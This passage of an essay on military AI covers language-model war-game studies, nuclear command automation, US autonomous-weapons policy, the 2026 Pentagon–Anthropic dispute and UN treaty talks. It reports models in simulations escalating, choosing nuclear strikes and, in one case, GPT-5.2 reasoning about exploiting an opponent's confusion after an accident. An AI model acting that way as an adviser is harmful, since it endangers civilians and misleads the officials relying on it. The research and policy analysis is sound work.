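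This scoring treats cooperation as the right answer, which makes sense for a model that faces its own copy, but a real minister faces a rival who may cheat. If one country's adviser were Claude Opus 4.5 and the other's were Grok 4.1 Fast, the first country could end up the only one without the weapons. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the results were six points worse on average, and most of that drop fell on the most cooperative models.

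### How well the games predict real advice

The rules of a simulated war can reward the escalation that researchers then observe. In Payne's game, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. The victory conditions did not include civilian deaths. Refusing to make concessions was therefore often a sensible way to play, so it is weak evidence of what the same model would advise a government that wanted its cities to survive.

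*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tests nine models in a scenario designed to make nuclear attack the winning move. The model advises a country whose opponent has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate. The prompt says that the leadership expects to win and doesn't mention civilians. Five of the models launched in most runs, whatever the language of the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, launched in 93% of English runs but only 17% of Japanese ones when the two countries were evenly matched.

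The language the model reasoned in affected its decisions more than the language of the prompt. In a separate test where its side was already winning, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English about an English prompt, but in only 37% when told to reason in Japanese about the same prompt. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned the moral harm of an attack.

Touchent presented the decision as an academic game partly because several models refuse to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike. A model used as a real adviser might refuse too, although a military customer would probably want one that answers.

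A model can also give different advice when asked the same question again. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and models gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and something milder in others. A staff officer could ask several times and treat disagreement as a warning, but consistent answers could still be bad advice. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

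Changing which country the models advised had a larger effect than changing the wording. Models chose nuclear threats or attacks in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and suggested a nuclear strike raised the rate by at most eight percentage points. The gap between the two countries may partly reflect real differences in policy.

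Fixed options can also make models look less flexible than they are. When the researchers added "None of the above" to some arms control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. AI advisers in real use can make such proposals, and they also have access to intelligence reports and to officers who ask follow-up questions. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the complete system an organisation will use, because its prompts and documents can change what the model does.

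Few studies compare models directly with people. Lamparth and colleagues had models and national security experts play the same game, which simulated a crisis between the United States and China and offered no nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues included human players.

People are not always restrained in simulations either. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game involving senior officials, the conflict ended in all-out nuclear war. In laboratory versions of the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperate roughly half the time, though the stakes are usually small sums of money. Real leaders have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but Payne points out that this is a short record and that nobody knows how leaders would behave under greater pressure. The studies give good reason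 to distrust a model's advice in a crisis, but they don't show that people would do better.

### Automating nuclear decisions

Scharre calls the central problem of nuclear command the "always/never dilemma". The weapons must always work when an authorised leader orders an attack and must never work otherwise. These aims conflict because more checks before a launch make an accident less likely but give an enemy a better chance of destroying the weapons or killing the leaders before anyone can retaliate.

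Nuclear forces already use a lot of automation. Early-warning systems rely on it to alert people to incoming missiles, and command systems use it to retarget missiles quickly (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, 2019). Some of this automation has been involved in near-accidents.

In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. A program that passed on every detected launch would have sent the warning to his superiors.

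False alarms are a serious problem because real attacks are rare. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack and gives one false alarm every ten years. If a real attack comes once in a thousand years, there will be a hundred false alarms for each real attack, so about 99% of alarms will be false. A system that launched automatically in response to these alarms would almost certainly start a war by mistake.

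Better AI could reduce false alarms, but engineers would struggle to test it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that there are no training data for nuclear wars. Scharre describes VRYAN, a Soviet program from the 1980s that was supposed to estimate the chance of a surprise American attack from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. Soviet intelligence officers had an incentive to send in reports, so they sent bogus ones. A modern model could process far more reports, but it would still depend on people to write accurate ones.

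Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person is willing to doubt the machine. People tend to trust computers too much, which psychologists call automation bias, and Schwartz and Horowitz worry that the next officer in Petrov's position might simply believe the warning.

Even so, states have reasons to automate. The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system called Dead Hand to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Once someone had activated it, sensors monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion. If the system detected one and could not contact the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a junior official in a bunker. Such a system can arguably make a crisis safer, because leaders who know that retaliation is certain have less reason to act on a doubtful warning.

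*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) examines a more aggressive use of AI, in which a leader lets a computer decide whether to carry out a threat. Threats against a nuclear-armed country are hard to make believable because carrying them out would invite destruction. A computer doesn't take that danger into account unless somebody programs it to. A leader who hands over the decision gives up the ability to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

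They tested the idea in three survey experiments. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO responds with missiles or aircraft. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision to launch, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically. Among 800 British adults, automation raised the estimated chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points, and the share who strongly opposed defying the threat rose from 11% to 20%. In a second survey of about 1,060 people, automation again raised the estimated chance of nuclear use, but its effect on willingness to back down was too small to distinguish from random variation.

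The third experiment involved 117 British members of parliament, whose answers are more relevant because politicians would make the decision. Automation made them about nine points less likely to support defying Russia, although they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% with or without it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members felt less certain of their estimates when a computer was in control.

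The surveys probably overstate how well such a threat would work, because they told respondents that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on. The same researchers concede in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) that outsiders could hardly verify that, since no state would share the program's code, and that a state would be tempted to bluff. Automation could also backfire. In their 2025 paper, they found that an automated threat made the British public more supportive of military spending than a vague one did.

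### Delays, hotlines and circuit breakers

The simplest safeguard is a delay that gives people time to check a warning or recommendation before acting on it. In a declaration quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, a group of Nobel laureates asked nuclear-armed states to allow more time for such decisions and to involve at least two people in them. A state can safely wait only if its forces would survive an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore recommend that nuclear states make their ability to retaliate more secure, which would also reduce the temptation to build another Dead Hand.

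Hotlines let leaders explain what their forces are doing. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Payne's simulated accidents illustrate why explanations matter. They occurred in 86% of the games, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one. After one accident, however, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it unpredictable and that it could exploit this.

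Talking can make things worse if one side takes reassurance as a sign that it can safely push harder, as models did in Cobben and colleagues' games of Chicken. Those results are a reason to prefer a hotline between people to one between their AI advisers, and to use a mediator if two hostile governments can find one they both trust.

Nobody could halt two armies the way an exchange's circuit breaker halts trading. An army can still limit its own systems, for instance by making a ship's software hand control back to the crew after a certain number of shots. This would help stop an accidental clash, but an enemy who learned the number could use cheap drones to trigger the limit and then launch its main attack.

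A ban on automated nuclear launch is easier to define than a limit on the speed of warfare. Schwartz and Horowitz propose a binding treaty that would go further than the informal understanding between the United States and China. They admit that compliance might be impossible to verify, but think a public promise would give states more to lose by cheating. Such a treaty would still allow a leader to order an attack based on an AI system's assessment that nobody had time to check.

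## Limits set by national governments and AI companies

Governments can restrict their own armies without a treaty. The United States has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. AI companies can add limits through their contracts to supply the military. In 2026 the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, went to court after the company insisted on two such limits.

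### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's current directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts, and three to approve it again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, must agree both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. If engineers later make a big change to the algorithms, the targets or the place of use, the weapon needs both approvals again.

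Testers have to show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. If it can't finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask an operator for instructions. Testers of the truck-hunting drone described earlier would try it against jamming and decoys, and check what it does if its time runs out over a village. Lawyers also review each weapon, and trained operators must have a clear way to switch its functions on and off.

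Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks by shooting at objects such as missiles. A close-in gun like the Phalanx can qualify for this second exemption. The directive does not apply to cyberweapons, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

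The directive's best-known requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to choose or approve each target. A commander who sends an autonomous drone to an area where only enemy vehicles are moving may have exercised enough judgment by choosing the area. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) points out that the phrase has never had a clear definition. The directive also does not ban any weapon, as Michael Horowitz, then in charge of emerging technology policy, told reporters when the Pentagon released the 2023 version, according to Breaking Defense.

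The Pentagon has since described the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026 it said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That is true only if switching the weapon on counts as being in the loop, because the senior review exists for weapons that attack without a person approving each target.

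In its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, Britain's Ministry of Defence opposes weapons that operate without "context-appropriate" human involvement. This is firmer than the American directive, which rules out no weapon in advance. But the ministry accepts that setting a weapon's limits before launch can count as human involvement, so the British policy could also allow a radar-hunting munition. Both policies rely on the word "appropriate", and in each country the department that wants the weapon decides what it means.

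### Trump's order and the defence bill

On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days to update the directive. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is mainly about adopting AI faster. It gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing rules so they can quickly bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers. It also rescinds Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and its accompanying guidance, which had required agencies to keep a person in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

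The deadline for the new directive passed on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the public rule.

The order requires AI systems to respect the chain of command and the Pentagon to review the directive every year, but it gives few other details about what the update should change. A week after Trump signed it, Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and allies. Gallego (2026) asked how Hegseth would reduce the risks if the new version sped up deployment, shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. An update could also broaden the rules. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would close part of the gap that leaves targeting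 software outside rules written for drones and missiles.

Congress could take some of these decisions away from the Pentagon. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would turn the existing review process into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish it alone. According to Liang, the draft would also require autonomous weapons to:

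- allow human operators to supervise them and to intervene or stop them
- have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control
- keep records of how they selected their targets

The draft would also ban using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but not using it to choose nuclear targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a record of failures and near misses. Both parties accepted the text, which comes largely from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. It also includes parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly that aimed to guarantee "ultimate human responsibility" (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

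The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. The supervision requirement could still cause problems for drones designed to keep working when the enemy jams their radios. That would depend largely on whether a weapon must be supervised throughout an attack or must only allow supervision. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that these weapons work, but the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

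The House passed a less detailed version on 22 July that would tell the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but let it decide how to address them. Senators and representatives then negotiated a compromise, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December. The compromise, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones and on autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. Even if the committee's general rules survive, they won't be binding until both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it. Until then, Hegseth can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without asking Congress.

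### The Pentagon against Anthropic

Anthropic was willing to work for the military and had loosened its terms for national security customers. But its contracts still barred the use of its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The company said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violated fundamental rights. Only the first reason depends on how reliable AI is, so it could disappear as AI improves. In his January essay, Dario Amodei accepts that democracies may need autonomous weapons.

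On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. This conflicted with Anthropic's terms, because no American law forbids autonomous weapons. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei said that the Pentagon had the right to choose its contractors and that he would help it switch smoothly to another.

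Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk" and said no military contractor could do business with it. The government more often gives this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude as soon as practical, and within 180 days. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business.

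Trump's June order extended the policy to other suppliers. Agencies must now make sure that no company can block, disable or secretly change AI that troops depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring takes this to cover companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

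### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had used two laws to label Anthropic a risk, so the company had to challenge him in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public views, and had not given it enough notice or a chance to respond. She also found that the law at issue in her court covers dangers such as sabotage, and that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, stresses that she left the Pentagon free to replace Claude.

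On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the case over the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law about the security of government purchases. The majority found it reasonable to treat Anthropic as a risk after its refusal, and rejected the claim of retaliation. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail.

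| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Measures at issue | First designation, government-wide ban, ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Second designation, under the 2018 law |
| Did the government retaliate? | Yes | No |
| Practical result | Other agencies and military contractors may do business with Anthropic | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems, including work that contractors do on them |

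Both results can stand. For example, a company that makes aircraft parts for the air force may use Claude to run its payroll, but the Pentagon can stop it from building Claude into military software. The judges' reasoning is harder to reconcile. Because the laws differ, the same refusal might count as a risk under one and not the other. But the judges also disagreed about why Hegseth acted, and his motive cannot have depended on which law he cited.

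On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those that show no hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government can also appeal against Lin's ruling. Writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

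### What OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Trump's ban. The parts of the contract it published let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes". They also forbid using the models to direct autonomous weapons independently, but only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. This restriction forbids very little, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to choose each target. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted he had rushed the deal.

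OpenAI also set a more practical limit by saying that its models would run only on cloud servers, under its own safety controls. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach those servers, so it cannot use OpenAI's models to pick a target. A cloud model could still choose targets for drones that have a link.

Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the lawful-use standard for classified systems in February, without announcing any exceptions. The Information reported that Google followed in April. Google's contract reportedly says the models are not intended for mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful operations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have therefore all put similar concerns in writing, and the main difference is whether the supplier or the Pentagon decides when a use violates those limits.

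In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone video for the Pentagon, and around a dozen resigned. Google did not renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who had signed the 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

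Researchers protested again in 2026. Hundreds of employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter backing Anthropic's two limits. More than 30 of them, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, supported the company in a court brief. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned over its agreement. These protests produced at most some extra wording, whereas the 2018 protest had ended a contract. Management probably had more to lose this time, since the Pentagon had just penalized a company that refused.

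### Should a supplier or the government decide?

The government's strongest argument is that if a company can forbid a lawful use that it dislikes, a few executives gain a say in how the country fights. Voters cannot hold Amodei accountable by removing him, as they can a president. The Pentagon told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

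People who admire Anthropic's limits might dislike another company's. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships, saying he did not want to take part in a major escalation. Musk and Amodei both used their power as suppliers to restrict a war, and anyone who defends only one of them needs a principle that distinguishes the two cases. One possible principle is that a supplier should announce its limits before the customer comes to depend on the product.

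Anthropic announced its limits, and its defenders can appeal to freedom of contract. A manufacturer often knows best what its product cannot do safely, and a customer who disagrees can buy elsewhere. Requiring that uses be "lawful" also protects people less than it seems to. Hegseth can rewrite the directive on autonomous weapons himself. American agencies can lawfully buy commercial data about people's movements and purchases without a warrant, and AI could combine these data into a detailed profile of almost anyone.

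The democratic argument would be stronger if Congress had made the decision. Instead, a cabinet secretary demanded the change, while members of both parties on a Senate committee wanted tighter rules. The government also went further than the argument supports. The argument justifies hiring another supplier, a step Anthropic had accepted from the start, but hardly a ban on unrelated business between Anthropic and an aircraft manufacturer.

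Lin found that Anthropic's two limits existed only in the contract. Once the Pentagon had installed Claude, the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see directly how the military used the model. Anthropic therefore could not have switched Claude off in the middle of a battle because it disapproved, which answers part of Katsas's worry about models that shut down. But a model can also refuse a request because of its training, without anyone at the company deciding that it should. Such refusals are a real problem for an army, but testing before deployment should largely reveal them, and the Pentagon could write the behaviour it needs into its contracts.

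*Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) describes a similar division of power in AI governance as a whole. States have great power over markets, infrastructure and AI companies, while a few companies decide what to build and with what safeguards. Anthropic could decide what to sell, but the government could make that decision very expensive.

### Whether one refusal restrains anything

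A buyer needs only one willing supplier. If there were four suppliers and each independently had a 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all four would refuse would be 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 6%. The real chance in 2026 was probably lower, because punishing one company gave the others a reason to accept. The Pentagon also lost little quality by switching from Anthropic, since OpenAI's and xAI's best models were nearly as good.

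Project Maven is the clearest precedent. Other companies continued the project after Google withdrew. Google's employees kept their own work out of it for a few years, which may have mattered a great deal to them, but there is little sign that this protected anyone on the ground.

A refusal by a company like Anthropic has even less effect on autonomous weapons. An army does not need Claude to recognise a truck, because the far smaller targeting models already in use in Ukraine can do it. Large language models are well suited to mass surveillance, however, because it involves reading millions of people's messages and connecting them with other records. Anthropic's refusal therefore withheld a tool more useful for surveillance than for drones, though its rivals could supply one too.

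The dispute with Anthropic had larger indirect effects than direct ones. Liang attributes the wave of bills in the Senate to unease about the administration's changes to military AI policy, and the dispute was the most public part of those changes. It also pressured OpenAI to publish and amend terms that might otherwise have stayed secret. But it gave the White House a reason to write rules against dependence on any one company, which will make the next refusal easier to ignore.

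A joint refusal would be much more powerful. The companies' position resembles the stag hunt described earlier, in that holding back benefits a company only if the others do the same. The employees wrote their open letter to try to give each company confidence in the others. However, a formal agreement between competitors to refuse a customer could break antitrust law, and the Pentagon would still have alternatives, because Trump's order allows agencies to adapt open-source models or develop their own.

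## International limits on military AI

Restraining several countries' armies at once requires an agreement between governments, because Directive 3000.09 applies only to American forces and a company's contract only to its customers. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. On 21 November 2026 they gave themselves until 2028 to write an "instrument", but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

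### Ban some weapons, regulate the rest

Most governments that want new rules favour a two-tier approach. States would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use in compliance with international humanitarian law, and regulate all others. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report growing support for this structure but no agreement on which weapons and uses to ban.

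A ban on weapons that nobody can use lawfully is partly circular, because the law already forbids them. Supporters answer that engineers and commanders need to know which weapons those are before a war starts. Opponents see no need for a treaty that repeats existing law.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) version avoids the circularity by naming the properties that make a weapon unacceptable. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand and predict, and those designed or used to target people. It would allow the rest to attack only "military objectives by nature", limit the duration, area and scale of their use, and keep them away from places where civilians are present.

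That phrase comes from the law on targets, under which an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. An army truck is military by nature, but a bakery van full of shells is military only by use. Under the ICRC's rule, the truck-hunting drone could attack the army truck, but a person would have to choose to attack the van. This suits what software can do, since it has to recognise a type of object and not work out how it is being used. But an army could protect its ammunition from autonomous drones by moving it in bakery vans, which would put real bakers at risk from all other weapons.

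The ban on unpredictable weapons needs a threshold for how predictable a weapon must be. If users must foresee every individual target, a radar-hunting munition would be banned, because its users don't know which radar it will find. If users only need to know a weapon's error rate, many weapons would meet the threshold in the conditions where engineers tested them but not elsewhere.

A ban on targeting people is clearer. It would still let a drone attack a tank with a crew inside, because the target is the tank. The best argument for the ban is that it is illegal to attack soldiers who have surrendered or are badly wounded, and on camera they often look much like other soldiers. The best argument against it is that armies facing infantry assaults, such as Ukraine's, would lose much of what they want from autonomy.

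### What the September report kept and lost

The CCW's expert group had three years to draft elements of an instrument, and adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. In the report, the group characterised autonomous weapons and affirmed that complying with the law requires control and human judgement. It also listed measures to reduce risk and to keep people accountable for what the weapons do. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the group, called this "a monumental result", according to the United Nations transcript of a meeting the following week.

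Many delegates at that meeting were less pleased. The final text left out both of the bans that the ICRC wants. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The group removed references to:

- the design and development of weapons
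- international law other than humanitarian law
- ethical considerations
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

Norway's delegate also regretted the loss of a requirement that a person authorise major changes to a weapon's mission or targets.

Dropping traceability, the ability to reconstruct why a weapon attacked what it did, makes the paragraphs on accountability hard to apply. Dropping ethics changes less, because governments disagree about what ethics requires and no court would enforce it.

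The American delegate said the group had run out of time on some subjects, such as when a modified weapon needs a new review. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

Everyone agreed that the group had completed its task. The ICRC's representative told delegates that the mandate had been fulfilled and argued that the next step was to create the instrument.

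### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on new rules, ABC News reports. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened to the proposal. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty.

On Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda, forcing some formal meetings to be cancelled. A clear majority nevertheless backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within one year. By Thursday evening, every important part of the text was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on. One alternative replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". Another would have the protocol mainly clarify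 existing law.

On Friday somebody proposed a "framework protocol", but nobody seemed sure what the term meant. The pro-treaty side then gradually gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. Delegates murmured that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

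The new wording looks less like a defeat beside the group's earlier mandates, which United Nations (2022) and United Nations (2025) documents reproduce:

| Year of decision | Task |
|---|---|
| 2021 | "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The verb is back to what it was in 2021, but the task has become more definite each time. Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the conference, said the work would establish which weapons to ban and which to regulate, according to Sputnik's *各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议* (2026). So at least in his reading, the two-tier idea remains, even though the words for it are gone.

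The word "negotiate" would have put more political pressure on Russia, but it would not have removed Russia's veto. Any state could have joined the negotiations and blocked the result in 2028. Consensus among 128 parties is difficult even when nobody tries to obstruct it. If each party independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance of all accepting it would be 0.99<sup>128</sup>, or about 28%. The CCW adopted its most recent protocol, on unexploded munitions, in 2003.

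### What governments want, and their reasons

Russia is the firmest opponent of new rules. Its delegate said in September that international humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons with AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. He also said autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Russia wants the CCW to remain a place for discussion and considers discussing the subject elsewhere counterproductive.

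The United States also opposes binding rules but is keener on technical work. Its delegate asked for several more years, more sessions a year, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how each country applies the law. Bruun and colleagues report that the United States considers human judgement and control useful guidance for obeying the law but not an existing legal duty. It voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against one in 2025. It also opposed a 2025 resolution on military AI, saying the resolution risked a move towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

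Israel too changed its vote on autonomous weapons, from abstention to opposition. In September its delegate stressed that the agreed elements do not prejudge the form of an instrument, and gave few other reasons. Israel makes the Harpy, so it has an obvious interest.

India wants more time for discussion. It argues that countries face different security situations and that rules must not stigmatise a technology with peaceful uses or create competing standards. Pakistan, its main rival, supports negotiations.

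China's position is harder to classify. It supports developing rules by consensus within the CCW, and it abstained on the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, whose features include being impossible to stop after launch and being able to learn to exceed human expectations. A drone that its operators can shut down after launch would not fit that description, so China could support such a ban without giving up any weapon it is likely to want.

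Britain's delegate welcomed the September report and asked for a new mandate that could win broad support and draw on legal, military and technical experts, but did not ask for a treaty. Britain values the CCW because the main military powers are in it, and pressing for binding rules could break the consensus they had just reached.

Supporters of a treaty include much of Latin America and Africa and several European countries. Austria's delegate argued that without common rules, each country will interpret existing law in its own way, which could undermine it. The delegate also argued that another round of discussion would settle nothing. Mexico's delegate said that the legal and political response had to move as quickly as the technology. Norway and Switzerland want a binding instrument but would accept one that also contains non-binding guidance.

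The main difficulty is getting the states that build and operate autonomous weapons to join a binding instrument. Singapore's delegate said such an instrument may be the gold standard but would "hardly be considered effective" without them.

### Why the number of supporters varies

Supporters of new rules cite totals of about 100, about 130 and more than 160 countries, which count different kinds of support. The highest comes from a UN General Assembly vote in December 2025, when 164 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, 6 voted against and 7 abstained. But the resolution only asked the CCW's parties to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations", so a government could vote for it without wanting a treaty. The total also depends on which countries are present. The same resolution had received 156 votes in committee a few weeks earlier (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

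Campaigners count about 130 governments that have spoken in favour of a legally binding instrument, alone or through a group, including some outside the CCW. After the November conference, Reuters put support for binding rules at around 100 countries (Chronicle.lu, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026).

The strictest count includes only governments ready to start negotiating on the expert group's text. Human Rights Watch counts 76, of which 70 are parties to the CCW, about 55% of its members. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the number rose from over 40 to over 70 in one week of March 2026, partly because a group of African states joined the call for negotiations.

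None of these totals is decisive for a treaty under the CCW, because a single country can block it by objecting. The totals matter more for a treaty outside the CCW, though the military strength of the countries that don't sign matters as much as the number of signatures.

### A treaty outside the CCW

Governments have twice before negotiated weapons bans outside the CCW. In 1996 its parties agreed on limits on landmines that many considered too weak. Canada then invited willing governments to write a complete ban, which they finished in 1997. Norway led a similar process that produced a 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which release many small bombs over a wide area. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

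The landmine treaty influenced some countries that stayed out. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped, and the United States barely used them for three decades. But in 2024 it sent some to Ukraine, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left the treaty because they fear Russia. Al-Monitor (2026) mentions these withdrawals as part of the difficult background to the Geneva talks. Poland also abstained on the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons. A treaty that Russia's neighbours will not join would do little in the part of Europe where armies are most likely to use autonomous drones.

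The comparison with landmines is also weak because it was easier to turn the public against landmines. They stay in the ground and maim farmers and children for years after a war, whereas an autonomous drone leaves the same wreckage and wounds as a piloted one.

However, members could write stricter rules without Russia and the United States there to remove them. The rules could include the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people, forbid exports, and make it awkward for banks to finance manufacturers. This would do more to keep the weapons from armed groups and small dictatorships than to restrain the great powers. The ICRC (2026) stresses the advantage of acting early, as states did when they banned blinding lasers before their use became widespread. South Africa wants a treaty but warned in September against leaving the CCW, because separate forums could deepen the divisions.

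A less drastic option is to use Article 8 of the CCW, which Panama's delegate mentioned. It allows a majority of the parties to have a conference called to consider a new protocol. Seventy supporters are enough for that, but the conference would probably still decide by consensus, as is customary in the CCW.

### The General Assembly, summits and declarations

The General Assembly decides by vote, so no single country can block it. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. Supporters of rules for autonomous weapons could try the same approach, although a treaty would bind only the countries that joined it.

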